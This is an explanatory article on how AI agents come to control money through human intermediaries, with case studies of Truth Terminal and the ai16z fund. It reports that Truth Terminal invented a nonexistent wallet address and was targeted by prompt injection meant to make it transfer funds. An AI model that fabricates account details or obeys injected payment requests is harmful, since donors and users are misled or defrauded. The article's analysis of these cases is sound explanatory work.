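# AI agents holding money and assets through human intermediaries

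## What it means for an AI system to hold money

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as posting on social media, buying things or sending payments. Such agents already direct real money, and the press has sometimes written as if the money were theirs. For example, The Donut's newsletter item *How a bot created a new "meme religion"* (October 2024) called Truth Terminal, a bot that posts on X, the "first known autonomous AI millionaire in history". But no legal system is known to let software own money, so the bot's supposed fortune has to belong to a human intermediary, which is either a person or a company or foundation that people run.

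The Daily Dot was more doubtful about the same bot. It valued the wallet at nearly half a million dollars and traced the money to donations from traders in memecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens that start from a joke or trend and whose price depends on attention. In a post reproduced by the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, the bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, wrote that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a legal entity.

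The bot lacks legal personality. A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Law Commission of England and Wales, in *AI and the Law* (2025), treats personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that legal systems create, with a company's bundle smaller than a human's. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand also have a form of legal personality. Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a robot called Sophia in 2017, though the Commission adds that some commentators saw this as publicity. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says there is little doubt that a state could extend some kind of personality to AI systems if it wanted to. A legal commentary on Mondaq says that in the United States, AI can currently manage assets but cannot own them.

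Interest in AI systems holding money comes partly from writers who think these systems might gain influence by earning money lawfully rather than by force. Such a system would need somewhere to keep its earnings. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a small-scale hypothetical case in which a system finds its own funding and pays its own server costs, and so could run indefinitely without an identifiable owner.

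### Title, custody, spending authority and discretion

"Holding money" runs together four things that are worth keeping apart.

- Legal title is ownership that a court would recognise. If two people claim the same $10,000, title settles who gets it.
- Custody is practical possession of the passwords or keys that move the asset. A thief with a stolen password has custody and no title.
- Spending authority is permission to make payments from assets that someone else owns, usually within limits. An employee with a company card has this.
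- Discretion is the say over what the money is for. A charity's bookkeeper may make every payment and have no say at all over which causes the charity supports.

Most people have all four over the cash in their pockets, so one verb is enough to describe this. An AI agent can have any of them except title, in unusual combinations. One agent may have access to $10,000 but be instructed to buy one particular spare part, while another may have $50 and an instruction to do whatever seems interesting. The second has far more discretion, but a list of account balances would not show that.

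An agent's authority to spend is also less secure than it looks. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that this authority derives from the account holder, since the agent has no agreement of its own with the platform that runs the account. The paper regards it as legally unsettled whether the account holder may appoint software to exercise her rights, and it calls the missing rule the "delegation gap". A platform might therefore object to an agent's spending even when the account holder wants it.

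### Bank accounts, wallets and keys

A bank account is an entry in a ledger that the bank keeps. Before opening one, the bank checks who is behind it, a process known as "know your customer" (KYC). An AI agent has no passport or birth certificate, and *The Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that it cannot use ordinary financial services unless a legal entity sponsors it. Any bank account an agent pays from therefore belongs to someone else.

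This gives the bank a good deal of power over the agent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a chokepoint where the bank, or a government acting through it, can monitor payments, halt them or freeze the account. Banks can also often reverse a mistaken payment.

No single institution decides which cryptocurrency payments go through. Copies of the ledger, called a blockchain, are kept on many computers. Moving a coin requires a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a guide from staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that a crypto wallet contains keys, not coins. Each private key has a matching public key, which works like an e-mail address. Other people can use it to send assets to the wallet, but nobody can use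 it to take them out. The owner cannot change or replace a private key, and an owner who loses it loses the assets for good.

Crypto appeals to people who build agents mainly because a program can generate a key as easily as a person can, without showing identification. This makes it simple to set up an agentic wallet (a wallet or payment account that software can use without a human approving each payment), although ordinary payment companies can offer agentic wallets too.

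Exchanges that swap crypto for dollars usually still have to check their customers' identities, as do many firms that keep keys on their customers' behalf. Marino and Juels note that some users get around this by choosing exchanges that enforce the rules badly. Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers peg them to the dollar. An agent can hold stablecoins without a bank, but it still depends on the company that issues them. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it.

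Having the key to a coin gives someone control of it, but not necessarily ownership. A burglar who copies the key can spend the coin but has no right to it. The SEC guide tells investors that their keys "prove your ownership", which is fine as advice to beginners but confuses custody with title. Some lawmakers have moved the two closer together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a statute under which the person able to initiate a transfer is the presumptive owner. Even a rule like that probably wouldn't make an AI agent the presumptive owner, because it applies to a *person*.

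Custody can also be shared. A multisignature wallet has *n* keys, often held by different people, and a transfer needs signatures from at least *m* of them. If an agent's software has *k* keys, it can pay alone only if *k* ≥ *m*, and it can block everyone else from paying only if *n* − *k* < *m*. In a two-of-three wallet where the software has one key and two people have the others, the software needs a human co-signer to pay, and the two people can empty the wallet without it. In a two-of-two wallet shared by the software and one person, neither can pay without the other. The agent's control over a shared wallet therefore depends on all three numbers, not just on whether it has a key.

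### $10,000 held in four ways

Take the same $10,000 and the same agent, and change only the arrangement around them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the money | Who can stop a payment | Who can take the money | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each payment the agent proposes | The person | The person, by refusing; the bank | The person | The person, who approved it |
| The agent spends from a person's account up to a limit | The person | The person, by cutting the limit in time; the bank or card company | The person, all of it; the agent, up to the limit | Usually the person; possibly the developer or payment platform too |
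| A company owns the account and its director follows the agent's instructions | The company | The director; the bank | The director in practice, though not lawfully for personal use; the shareholders by lawful routes such as dividends | The company first; the director or founder in some circumstances |
| Only the software has the key, on a server a person rents | Unclear, but not the software; probably whoever supplied the money or runs the agent | Nobody, payment by payment; the person can switch off the server, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens | Nobody without the key, though whoever controls the server may be able to copy it | Whoever set the agent running, if anyone can find them |

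Now suppose the agent tries to send $3,000 to a seller who turns out to be a fraud.

A person who approves each payment can refuse one, but may stop reading the requests after approving forty without a problem. *AI and the Law* calls this automation complacency, in which operators watch a system less closely as it gets better.

A spending limit can block a large payment even when nobody is watching the account. If the agent may spend $500 a day, a $3,000 payment fails. But a fraudster could ask for $500 every day and empty a $10,000 account in 20 days if the owner never checks it. Allen and colleagues discuss a companion safeguard, the circuit breaker, which suspends an agent's permissions when its spending speeds up or departs from its declared behaviour, though a steady $500 a day might not trigger it.

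When a company holds the money, title belongs to a legal person that can have a bank account and sign contracts in its own name. The agent has neither title nor custody, and perhaps no formal authority, but it may have nearly all the discretion for as long as the director keeps doing what it proposes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) sketches a founder who engages a team of AI agents in place of staff and then leaves them to act with no human oversight. Such a business would still involve people. An English limited company, for example, must register, name its directors and the people with significant control over it, and file annual accounts. *The Agent Economy*, which proposes a separate financial system for agents, concedes that a shell company or trust leaves the agent dependent on human directors or beneficiaries. If the director declines to send the $3,000, the agent cannot make the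 payment itself and has no legal standing to challenge the decision.

If only the software has the key, the $3,000 payment goes through without anyone having a chance to refuse it, and Marino and Juels stress that nobody can reverse it afterwards. The person who rents the server can stop all further payments by switching it off, but that may destroy the only copy of the key. The remaining $7,000 would then stay visible on the blockchain, but nobody could spend it. Keeping the key from everyone but the software is also harder than it sounds, because someone with full control of an ordinary server can usually read what is stored on it, including keys.

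If an agent cheats a customer, somebody has to compensate her, and the software cannot. Lawyers therefore attribute the software's acts to a person or company behind it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, took this approach in a statement that the law firm Freshfields dates to 7 July 2026. AI systems cannot owe duties or incur liability. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that, as a result, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such, in the way that an employer is for an employee. The customer has to show that some person or company is responsible in its own right. That is easy against an owner who clicked "approve", but it gets harder as the human role shrinks. Allen and colleagues leave open who the operator is when an agent deploys and pays for its own services.

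### Three senses of scaling

Whether such arrangements can scale depends on what is supposed to grow.

One person can run many agents, but the time needed to approve their payments limits the number. If, for illustration, each agent proposes 50 payments a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, the owner of ten agents spends a little over four hours a day on approvals, and the owner of a hundred would need more than 41 hours. Spending limits remove that bottleneck because the owner sets a policy once and lets the software work within it. But a hundred agents with $100 each are still spending one person's $10,000, and they are no more independent than a single agent would be.

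Trust is the main constraint on giving each agent larger sums, since changing a limit from $500 to $500,000 takes only a few keystrokes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that the people behind AI agents will eventually find they can trust the agents only to an extent, and will withhold unlimited access to their bank accounts and digital wallets. Reports about crypto usually give paper value, which is the number of tokens times the latest price, but selling a memecoin with few buyers might bring in far less.

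The third sense is independence from the holder, which is tested when the agent's goals conflict with the holder's wishes. With approvals or limits, the holder prevails immediately. With a company, the director also prevails unless someone else has the standing and the wish to object. When only the software has the key, the holder can halt the agent but may be unable to recover the money, which is closer to a stalemate than to independence. Full independence would also need execution autonomy, a program's ability to keep running and acting even if its operator wants to stop it. A private key does not provide this, so an agent with sole control of $10,000 can still be shut down because the person renting its server stopped paying the bill.

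## Case report: Truth Terminal and its cryptocurrency

Truth Terminal is the best-known case of people giving money to an AI agent. In 2024 and early 2025, strangers sent cryptocurrency to wallets linked to the bot, and the paper value of the tokens reached tens of millions of dollars. But Andy Ayrey, who built the bot, managed the wallets himself until he began moving them to a foundation. The arrangement was therefore closest to the simplest one above, in which a person approves each payment an agent proposes.

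### Ayrey's chatbots and a $50,000 grant

Ayrey is a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand. In March 2024, according to Know Your Meme, he set up a website called the Infinite Backrooms for an endless conversation between two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus. In one of the conversations, the models made up a religion about Goatse, an obscene image that pranksters have been tricking people into looking at since 1999.

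He then fine-tuned a model, training it further on a smaller set of text, using his own chats with Claude. The online magazine Pirate Wires reported in March 2025 that he had wanted a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude without him. A coding mistake gave too much weight to the moments when he had made Claude refuse, and the model came out crude, funny and preoccupied with Goatse. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* says the original model was Llama 3 70B, which Meta released for others to adapt. In Agnew's interview, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey said the training text came to perhaps 500 megabytes.

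*An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025), a BBC article, dates the bot's first post on X to 17 June 2024, while Pirate Wires says July. Ayrey told Walker that he had connected the model to a program called World Interface, which lets it open applications, browse the web and talk to other AI systems. The model could not post without him, however. It wrote possible posts, and Ayrey chose from them. He thought it would be "irresponsible" to let the bot run entirely on its own, and if it was about to post something horrible, he would prompt it for more options.

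Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among the bot's first few dozen followers. In July 2024 he and the bot negotiated a grant publicly on X. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* lists requests for the bot's own computer processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". The bot also wrote that it planned to launch a crypto token. Walker adds that it asked for a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in Bitcoin. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) confirm the amount in *Truth Terminal*.

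Andreessen had wondered whether Ayrey was writing the jokes himself. In a podcast transcribed in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), Andreessen says that Ayrey sent him many chat logs, which persuaded him that the model was writing the jokes. He also concedes that giving the bot money in practice meant giving it to Ayrey.

The bot had been claiming to own a Bitcoin wallet that didn't exist. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* reports that the bot made up an address when Andreessen asked for one, and that Ayrey then created a real wallet and corrected the post. If Andreessen had sent the Bitcoin to the invented address, it would probably have been lost, since nobody had a key to it.

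The bot's first purchase was an image generator. Andreessen says that the bot negotiated with Ayrey for one because it could write memes but couldn't draw them, and that Ayrey built it for $1,000. That left $49,000. Ayrey was both the supplier and the only human in a position to refuse the payment.

### GOAT and the endorsement

On 10 October 2024 an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts about Goatse with a link to a new memecoin, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). Nobody has publicly established who made the coin. Lazar (2024) notes in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* that Ayrey had hinted in August that he might do something similar, but Ayrey told Walker that neither he nor the bot had created the coins that made them rich. Andreessen also denied being involved in creating GOAT or having any financial interest in it, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*.

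The bot then endorsed the token. The Information reports that it did so without prompting from Ayrey, and Blockworks called the choice "apparently independent". But Ayrey told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned GOAT, looked through the answers, and approved the post because nearly all of them were endorsements.

This difference matters because a language model can give a different answer each time someone runs it on the same question, since programs usually pick its words partly at random. Ayrey calls the alternatives branches, and he told Agnew that he selects among them and steers towards novelty. Someone who does this can greatly influence the bot's apparent opinions without writing anything. If a model praises some token in one draft out of 20 on average, a person who reads 20 drafts has a 64% chance of finding at least one that praises it.

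If Ayrey's account of the GOAT post is right, he didn't search for a rare answer, and the model had a strong tendency to endorse the token, at least when he asked the way he did. He describes a reasonable test of whether the endorsement came from the model, but his word is the only evidence for it. Ayrey also decided whether to ask, how to word the question and whether to publish the answer.

GOAT's price rose quickly after its launch. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reported that the market value of all GOAT tokens passed $300 million within six days, and The Information reported that it was above $500 million after ten. Lazar gives a high of $0.85 per token by 25 October, or almost $900 million in total. The total market value passed $1 billion about a month after the launch.

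The price fell at one point after some traders noticed spelling mistakes in the bot's posts and concluded that a human was writing them. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* quotes Ayrey's reply that language models make typos because they imitate text. Lazar agrees that the traders were mistaken. But the drop suggests that buyers were paying partly because they believed no human was behind the account, even though a human had been approving the posts all along.

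### Gifts, the hack and the foundation

Speculators often send new memecoins to well-known people, hoping they will promote the coins, and Truth Terminal was an obvious target. An X user asked the bot for a wallet address on Solana, the blockchain that GOAT runs on, and it replied with one. By 15 October the wallet held 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, along with other tokens that Arkham thought people might have sent as marketing. Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans later created thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and donated tokens to its wallet for visibility. This seems to have worked for Fartcoin, another token inspired by the bot's posts, which reached a total market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025.

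On 21 October, Ayrey disclosed that he also held 1.25 million GOAT, which IQ.wiki says he had received as gifts and had not traded. Lazar valued these tokens at over $800,000. Ayrey therefore had a personal stake in the token's price while choosing the posts that could move it. He promised not to trade on what he knew about the project, but outsiders would have found this hard to check, since anyone can open a new wallet anonymously.

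Many other people sent the bot messages designed to trick it into transferring funds to them, a technique called prompt injection. Lazar considered this pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Getting it to advertise tokens was easier. According to Pirate Wires, it once posted about a token after an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce the bot's contact with crypto promoters.

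Attackers had more success with Ayrey himself. On 29 October 2024, while he was on holiday in Thailand, hackers took over his personal X account and used it to advertise their own memecoin. Ayrey says they had used forged documents to impersonate him to the company managing his web domain, and he needed three days to get the account back. Some people suspected that he had staged the hack, but Walker reports that a respected blockchain investigator supported his story and linked the attack to a larger operation. The hackers didn't get into the crypto wallets or the bot's account. Ayrey says he later moved the bot's assets to a more secure wallet.

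In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. Pandey (2025, *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto*) says a review had found Ayrey legally responsible for both, and IQ.wiki says existing law treated the tokens as his personal property. The foundation could hire staff and buy computer hardware. CoinGape (2025) reports that Ayrey formed a council of "highly ethical humans" to serve as the bot's agents and advocates and to provide training data.

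It is hard to tell how far the foundation has got. Pirate Wires wrote in March 2025 that the foundation already let the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians, though any such contract would presumably bind the foundation, because the bot can't be a party to one. But in October 2025 Walker called the body the Truth Collective and wrote that it "will be a non-profit" that owns the assets until AI systems can own property. The reports do not give a place of registration or name the people who could overrule Ayrey, so it is unclear whether legal title has moved and, if it has, whether the transfer much reduces his control.

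There does not seem to be a published 2026 valuation of the wallet or a public account of the foundation's finances. Solana Compass's profile of the bot, as it stood in July 2026, still describes Ayrey as deciding which replies go out. This is some evidence that two years and a great deal of money did not make the bot post more independently.

### Whether the bot has ever been able to pay

Accounts conflict on whether Truth Terminal could use its wallet directly. Andreessen says Ayrey gave the bot a Bitcoin wallet and access to it, and MDZ says he connected the new wallet to the model's system. Lazar says the bot could act only through Ayrey, and IQ.wiki says it could produce text and memes but couldn't trade.

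These claims might be partly compatible. "Access" to a wallet could mean that the software had the private key and could use it to sign, or authorise, a transfer. It could also mean that the model could see the balance and type out a request for Ayrey to carry out. World Interface leaves open a third possibility, since a model that can operate a computer can in principle operate wallet software on it.

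The blockchain records that the right key was used, but not whether a person or a program used it. The $1,000 payment for the image generator is therefore weak evidence that the model could spend money itself, because Ayrey could have made the transfer to himself after the model agreed in text.

An exchange in October 2024 suggests that a human controlled at least the Solana wallet. After the bot posted that it had no autonomy because it had no wallet, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, asked whether its creator fully controlled the wallet it seemed to have, and offered to set up one that the bot could control itself. The bot responded by asking what species Russell was, possibly meaning Armstrong's dog, and the price of a memecoin named Russell jumped. There is no sign that the bot accepted the offer. Its statement that it had no wallet is weak evidence, because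 it had earlier claimed to have a Bitcoin wallet that didn't exist. Ayrey's post that month saying that he managed the wallet is better evidence.

The bot has probably never been able to sign a transaction on the wallet that received the memecoins, though it might have had some access to the much smaller Bitcoin wallet. No public evidence shows it making a payment that a human could not have stopped.

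Humans also seem to have made more of the spending decisions as the sums grew. Andreessen says the model asked for the image generator, and Ayrey says he consulted it about endorsing GOAT. In October 2024, Ayrey promised to leave the token holdings alone until there was a transparent governance process. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes discussions between Ayrey and a finance committee about the first big sale, in January 2025, but doesn't mention anyone consulting the model.

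### Reconciling the valuations

Reports of the bot's wealth range from about half a million dollars to $150 million. The highest figure was actually the market value of all GOAT tokens, nearly all of which belonged to other people. The Daily Dot traced the story's spread to an X post that it interpreted as saying the AI was essentially worth $150 million.

Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, counted more than 500 different tokens worth a combined $43 million.

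| Date | What the figure covers | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | The Solana wallet | $656,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October 2024 | The wallet's 1.93 million GOAT | $1 million | Lazar |
| About 23 January 2025 | The new treasury, after the Fartcoin sale | $43 million | Vasileva |
| Peak in 2025 | The bot's "crypto wallet" | $50 million | Walker |
| Peak in early 2025 | The bot's "crypto holdings" | $66 million | Walker |
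| Late 2024 | All GOAT in existence, at its peak | $1.3 billion | Pirate Wires |
| October 2025 | All GOAT in existence | $80 million | Walker |

Walker gives both $50 million and $66 million without explaining the difference. The smaller number may cover one wallet and the larger one everything held for the bot. The Fartcoin sale provides a rough check on the $66 million. Ayrey sold 15 million Fartcoin, which would have been worth about $22 million at the $1.45 price Vasileva quotes two days later. Adding that to her $43 million gives $65 million. Prices were moving so fast that the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that $66 million is a plausible total for shortly before the sale.

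GOAT made the bot famous but was never a large part of its paper fortune. Lazar's prices imply a supply of roughly a billion tokens, so at the peak market value of $1.3 billion each token was worth about $1.30, and the bot's 1.93 million were worth $2.5 million. By January, more than half of the paper fortune was in a token called BORI. Somebody had sent the bot 90,000 BORI for free, and Vasileva valued them at over $25 million.

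GOAT's market value later fell about 94%, from $1.3 billion to $80 million in October 2025. At that point, the 0.5% of the supply that Vasileva reports for the bot would have been worth about $400,000. The rest of the portfolio may have fallen by a different percentage, since BORI and the other holdings had their own prices. MDZ still repeats the $66 million figure, which was a peak from early 2025.

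### How paper value differs from money

All of these figures are paper values, each based on the latest price somebody paid for a small number of tokens. That price is a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for all of them.

Many memecoins trade through a pool, a program that holds tokens and money and trades with anyone. A common design keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If a pool holds 10 million tokens and $10 million, the price is the money divided by the tokens, or $1, and the product is 100 trillion.

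Suppose somebody has sent an AI agent another 10 million of the same tokens. A newspaper would report that the agent had $10 million. If its human intermediary sells all of them to the pool, the pool will have 20 million tokens and must hold $5 million to keep the product at 100 trillion. It pays out the other $5 million, half of what the newspaper reported. The new price is $5 million divided by 20 million tokens, or $0.25, so everyone else's tokens have lost three quarters of their paper value.

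More generally, if the pool holds *T* tokens and *D* dollars, selling *s* tokens brings in *D* × *s* / (*T* + *s*). The table shows the result for sales of different sizes, ignoring fees and assuming no new buyers appear.

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Money received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $99,010 | $0.98 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $909,091 | $0.83 |
| 10 million | $10 million | $5 million | $0.25 |
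| 50 million | $50 million | $8.33 million | $0.03 |

The seller can never get more than the $10 million in the pool, however many tokens she has. How much she can get depends on the size of her holding compared with the pool.

This explains why two observers could disagree about whether the bot was really rich, though both may well have been right. In October 2024 Lazar thought it could probably sell its GOAT for a good part of the quoted price, which is plausible because it held only about 0.2% of the supply of a heavily traded token. Three months later the portfolio's quoted value was far higher, and Vasileva wrote that nobody could readily sell the donated tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them.

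A holder can also be taxed on paper value. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the tokens to the bot without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their quoted value. If a tax office charged 30% on the $10 million gift in the example, the bill would be $3 million, or 60% of what the tokens could raise.

### What Ayrey sold

Public reports describe only one big sale, the Fartcoin deal. Ayrey and the finance committee accepted an anonymous offer to buy the tokens privately rather than through a pool or an exchange. ChainCatcher dates the sale to noon on 21 January 2025 and reports that the buyer agreed not to sell in a way that would affect market prices. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* quotes Ayrey as saying that the tokens had to be "held responsibly".

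Ayrey sold roughly three quarters of the Fartcoin, although the headline suggests he sold all of it. The deal covered 15 million tokens and left about 5.1 million, worth $7.4 million at the quoted price. (The figure in Vasileva's article is 5.1 billion, which must be a misprint, because that many would have been worth over $7 billion.)

None of these reports gives the price. It was probably lower than the quoted value of about $22 million, because a buyer who gives up the right to sell freely will usually want a discount. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the promise to hold the tokens responsibly, since the buyer was anonymous, at least to the public, and could presumably have passed the tokens on through other wallets.

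Part of the proceeds went into buying more GOAT, according to IQ.wiki. One of these purchases may have been a swap reported by CoinGape, in which a large holder exchanged 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Vasileva says many people thought the trader was connected to Truth Terminal. The bot's wallet held 1.93 million GOAT in October, and adding 3.07 million makes 5 million, or 0.5% of a billion, which is the share Vasileva gives for the bot's holding after the sale. This isn't proof, because other people could have sent GOAT to the wallet in the meantime.

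It is therefore not possible to say how much spendable money the bot's fame has produced. Andreessen's $50,000 was spendable, and the Fartcoin sale probably brought in millions. Much of the rest may always have been worth far less than its quoted value. Ayrey's research company, Upward Spiral, has funding from two venture capital firms and an independent investor, so its activity doesn't show that the tokens are covering its expenses.

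### The sceptics and Ayrey

Sceptics see a joke token that became valuable through promotion, with a human in control. The newsletter brainwormsusa called the reality "more prosaic" than the headlines, because the money came from crypto donations to a chatbot that posted a lot of memes. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compared the affair to an augmented reality game for speculators. Fabian Stelzer, who runs a platform for building AI agents, told Walker that the audience wanted to suspend its disbelief, and that current models have no desires. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, thought the project showed how people would soon use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money", though he did not accuse Ayrey of anything illegal.

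Most of the evidence above supports the sceptics on control. Ayrey chose the posts, approved the endorsement and managed the wallet. The model's personality also came from his conversations, although he told Walker that the training had only helped it draw on material already in Llama.

There is less support for the suspicion that Ayrey was running a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders talk up a token and then sell it to the people they have persuaded. The project seems to have bought GOAT where someone running such a scheme would have sold it, and it put restrictions on the buyer of its Fartcoin. But these facts concern the bot's treasury, and there is no comparable public account of what happened to Ayrey's own 1.25 million GOAT.

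Ayrey describes himself as a steward. He compared the bot to a badly behaved dog that he has to keep in line, but added that the dog was in a sense walking him, especially once people started giving it money. He told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf. He says he wants the bot to "own itself", and he regards the foundation as a temporary measure until the law allows this.

Ayrey may be a sincere steward, but this is very hard to verify. A steward is easiest to trust when he does what the beneficiary wants against his own wishes, and such cases are rare with Truth Terminal. Pirate Wires reports that the bot has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. If he accepted, he would be following its stated wishes but also enriching himself through a model trained on his own words, whereas refusing means overruling an agent that he says should be independent.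 Refusing seems clearly better, but it means that Ayrey's judgement decides what counts as the bot's real interest.

The case shows that a person can hold a very large paper fortune for an AI agent without the agent becoming any more independent. Between July 2024 and early 2025, the quoted value rose from $50,000 to $66 million, while Ayrey continued to approve the bot's posts. The number of people involved also grew. By the time of the hack, he had a chief technology officer and a head of security, and within three months there was also a finance committee, a council and a foundation, with lawyers advising on tax. Providing this much human attention for each of thousands of bots would be expensive.

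Truth Terminal is a poor guide to how much money other agents could attract. It had a grant from a famous investor and the novelty of being called the first AI millionaire, and its fans arrived during a memecoin boom. Speculators sent it tokens because its posts could move prices. A hundred similar bots would have to share the same attention, and most would probably receive very little.

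## Other reported cases, and how far each was autonomous

Some projects have made bolder claims than Truth Terminal's, presenting an AI agent as a fund manager or as a trader with its own wallet. These claims are easier to judge if we know where the money came from, who held the keys, who could overrule the agent and how each project turned out. The answers are patchy because most public information comes from promoters, the crypto press and people suing over their losses.

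### ai16z, a venture fund said to be run by an AI

ai16z launched on the Solana blockchain on 24 October 2024 as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that pools cryptocurrency and makes decisions by vote, usually giving more votes to people who hold more of its tokens. The word "autonomous" in the name doesn't imply that an AI is involved. The founder, Shaw Walters, named the fund after a16z, the usual abbreviation for Andreessen Horowitz, and presented an AI imitation of Marc Andreessen, called Marc AIndreessen, as its manager. The real firm had no connection with it.

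The money came from people who bought the fund's tokens. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024) explains that the fund used the platform Daos.fun, where a creator issues tokens to raise money and then trades with it for a fixed period, in this case a year. If the fund does well, holders can redeem their tokens for a share of the assets or sell them.

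The fund's assets and its tokens could therefore have very different values. In late October 2024, the fund held about $1 million, mostly in another of Walters's tokens, while the total market value of its own tokens briefly reached $96.6 million after Andreessen posted about it on X. Buyers at the peak were paying roughly $97 for each dollar in the fund. Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* gives a similar peak of $96 million but describes it as the value of the fund's assets, overstating them nearly a hundredfold.

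The project's claims about its AI were inconsistent from the start. In its launch statement, ai16z (2024) said it would operate "with a high degree of autonomy" in its early stages, and signed the statement in the name of Marc AIndreessen, "Founding AI". Three days later, Walters and a co-host answered questions in an audio session. According to the project's notes, ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), the agents were running on test servers and developers' machines. The developers hoped to remove their own control later by generating the keys inside hardware that would keep them secret. They planned to test the technology first, then simulate trades, and only then trade real assets. In its FAQ, the project likewise promised that the AI would trade by itself "in the near future".

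Protos reported that humans were making the trades and that a human controlled the private keys. The project's notes are stronger evidence, because ai16z had an interest in making its AI sound independent. It's therefore fairly safe to say that the AI was not running the fund when the token first took off.

Even if the planned system had worked perfectly, people would have had a lot of influence over it. Members would recommend tokens and state their confidence in each one. The software would track how the recommendations performed, and it would lower its trust in a member more after a confident tip failed than after a hesitant one did. The AI would give more weight to members with good records and to those who held more of the fund's tokens. Its role would be closer to choosing among human suggestions than to investing independently. The system could also reward the wrong people. If a member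 recommended a thinly traded coin she already owned, the fund's purchase would push up the price, which might improve her record.

Humans also handled the project's other money. In its 1 November recap, ai16z (2024) reported that an investor with 16% of the tokens had donated most of them, apparently 11% of the total supply, to pay for development and reward contributors. At The Block's late-October market value of about $50 million, the donation would have been worth about $5.5 million on paper, more than five times what the fund held. The project put its creator funds in a multisignature wallet, and partners ran its X account.

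Someone speaking for ai16z later told ChainCatcher in an interview that the AI was already trading, and that it sold assets when the market was doing badly. ElizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents*, a page on the project's website in January 2025, called ai16z "the first DAO led by AI agents" and claimed more than $25 million under management. The total market value of its tokens peaked above $2.6 billion that month, so the fund's claimed assets were still only about 1% of that value.

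The AI may have been making some real trades by then, but outsiders would have found this hard to confirm. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains that a developer who has once seen an agent's passwords or keys can't prove that he has forgotten them, or that he isn't stepping in. If he changes how the agent behaves, its followers can't detect that either. As with Truth Terminal's wallet, the blockchain's records couldn't settle the question.

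### The collapse of ai16z and the lawsuit

The token peaked at about $2.47 on 2 January 2025. It fell 39% within eight days and 92% by March, according to a summary of the later complaint in Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm*. The most profitable trader had made $39 million by 11 January. Andreessen Horowitz had demanded a name change, and in late January Walters renamed the project ElizaOS, after its free software for building AI agents. That software became the project's main business.

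In October and November 2025, the project replaced the old token with a new one and increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Holders needed ten new tokens for each old one to keep their share of the supply. The complaint alleges that they got only six, or 60% of the new supply in total. Someone who had owned 1% of the old tokens would have ended up with 0.6% of the new ones. The plaintiff says the other 40% went to insiders, including 15% to undisclosed private investors and 10% to the team and contributors.

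Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York in April 2026 against Walters, Eliza Labs, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, the DAO and 50 unnamed parties. The launch statement had called Marc AIndreessen the fund's founder, but it was not a defendant because software cannot be sued. The complaint identified at least 3,945 wallet addresses that had lost money.

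The suit made several separate allegations:

- The project advertised an autonomous AI agent when humans were operating it.
- Walters and other insiders controlled a fund that they had marketed as governed by an independent agent.
- A wallet linked to a managing partner known as "Logan" sold tokens immediately before Walters made a market-moving announcement.
- The replacement of the token diluted existing holders without prior public disclosure.

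The project's notes support the first allegation for October 2024, though not necessarily for later months. It is harder to say whether this amounted to deception. The launch statement claimed a high degree of autonomy, which could have misled buyers who read nothing else, but the FAQ said that the AI wasn't trading yet and promised that autonomy for the future. The allegation about "Logan" depends on connecting a wallet to a person, which blockchain records alone can't do.

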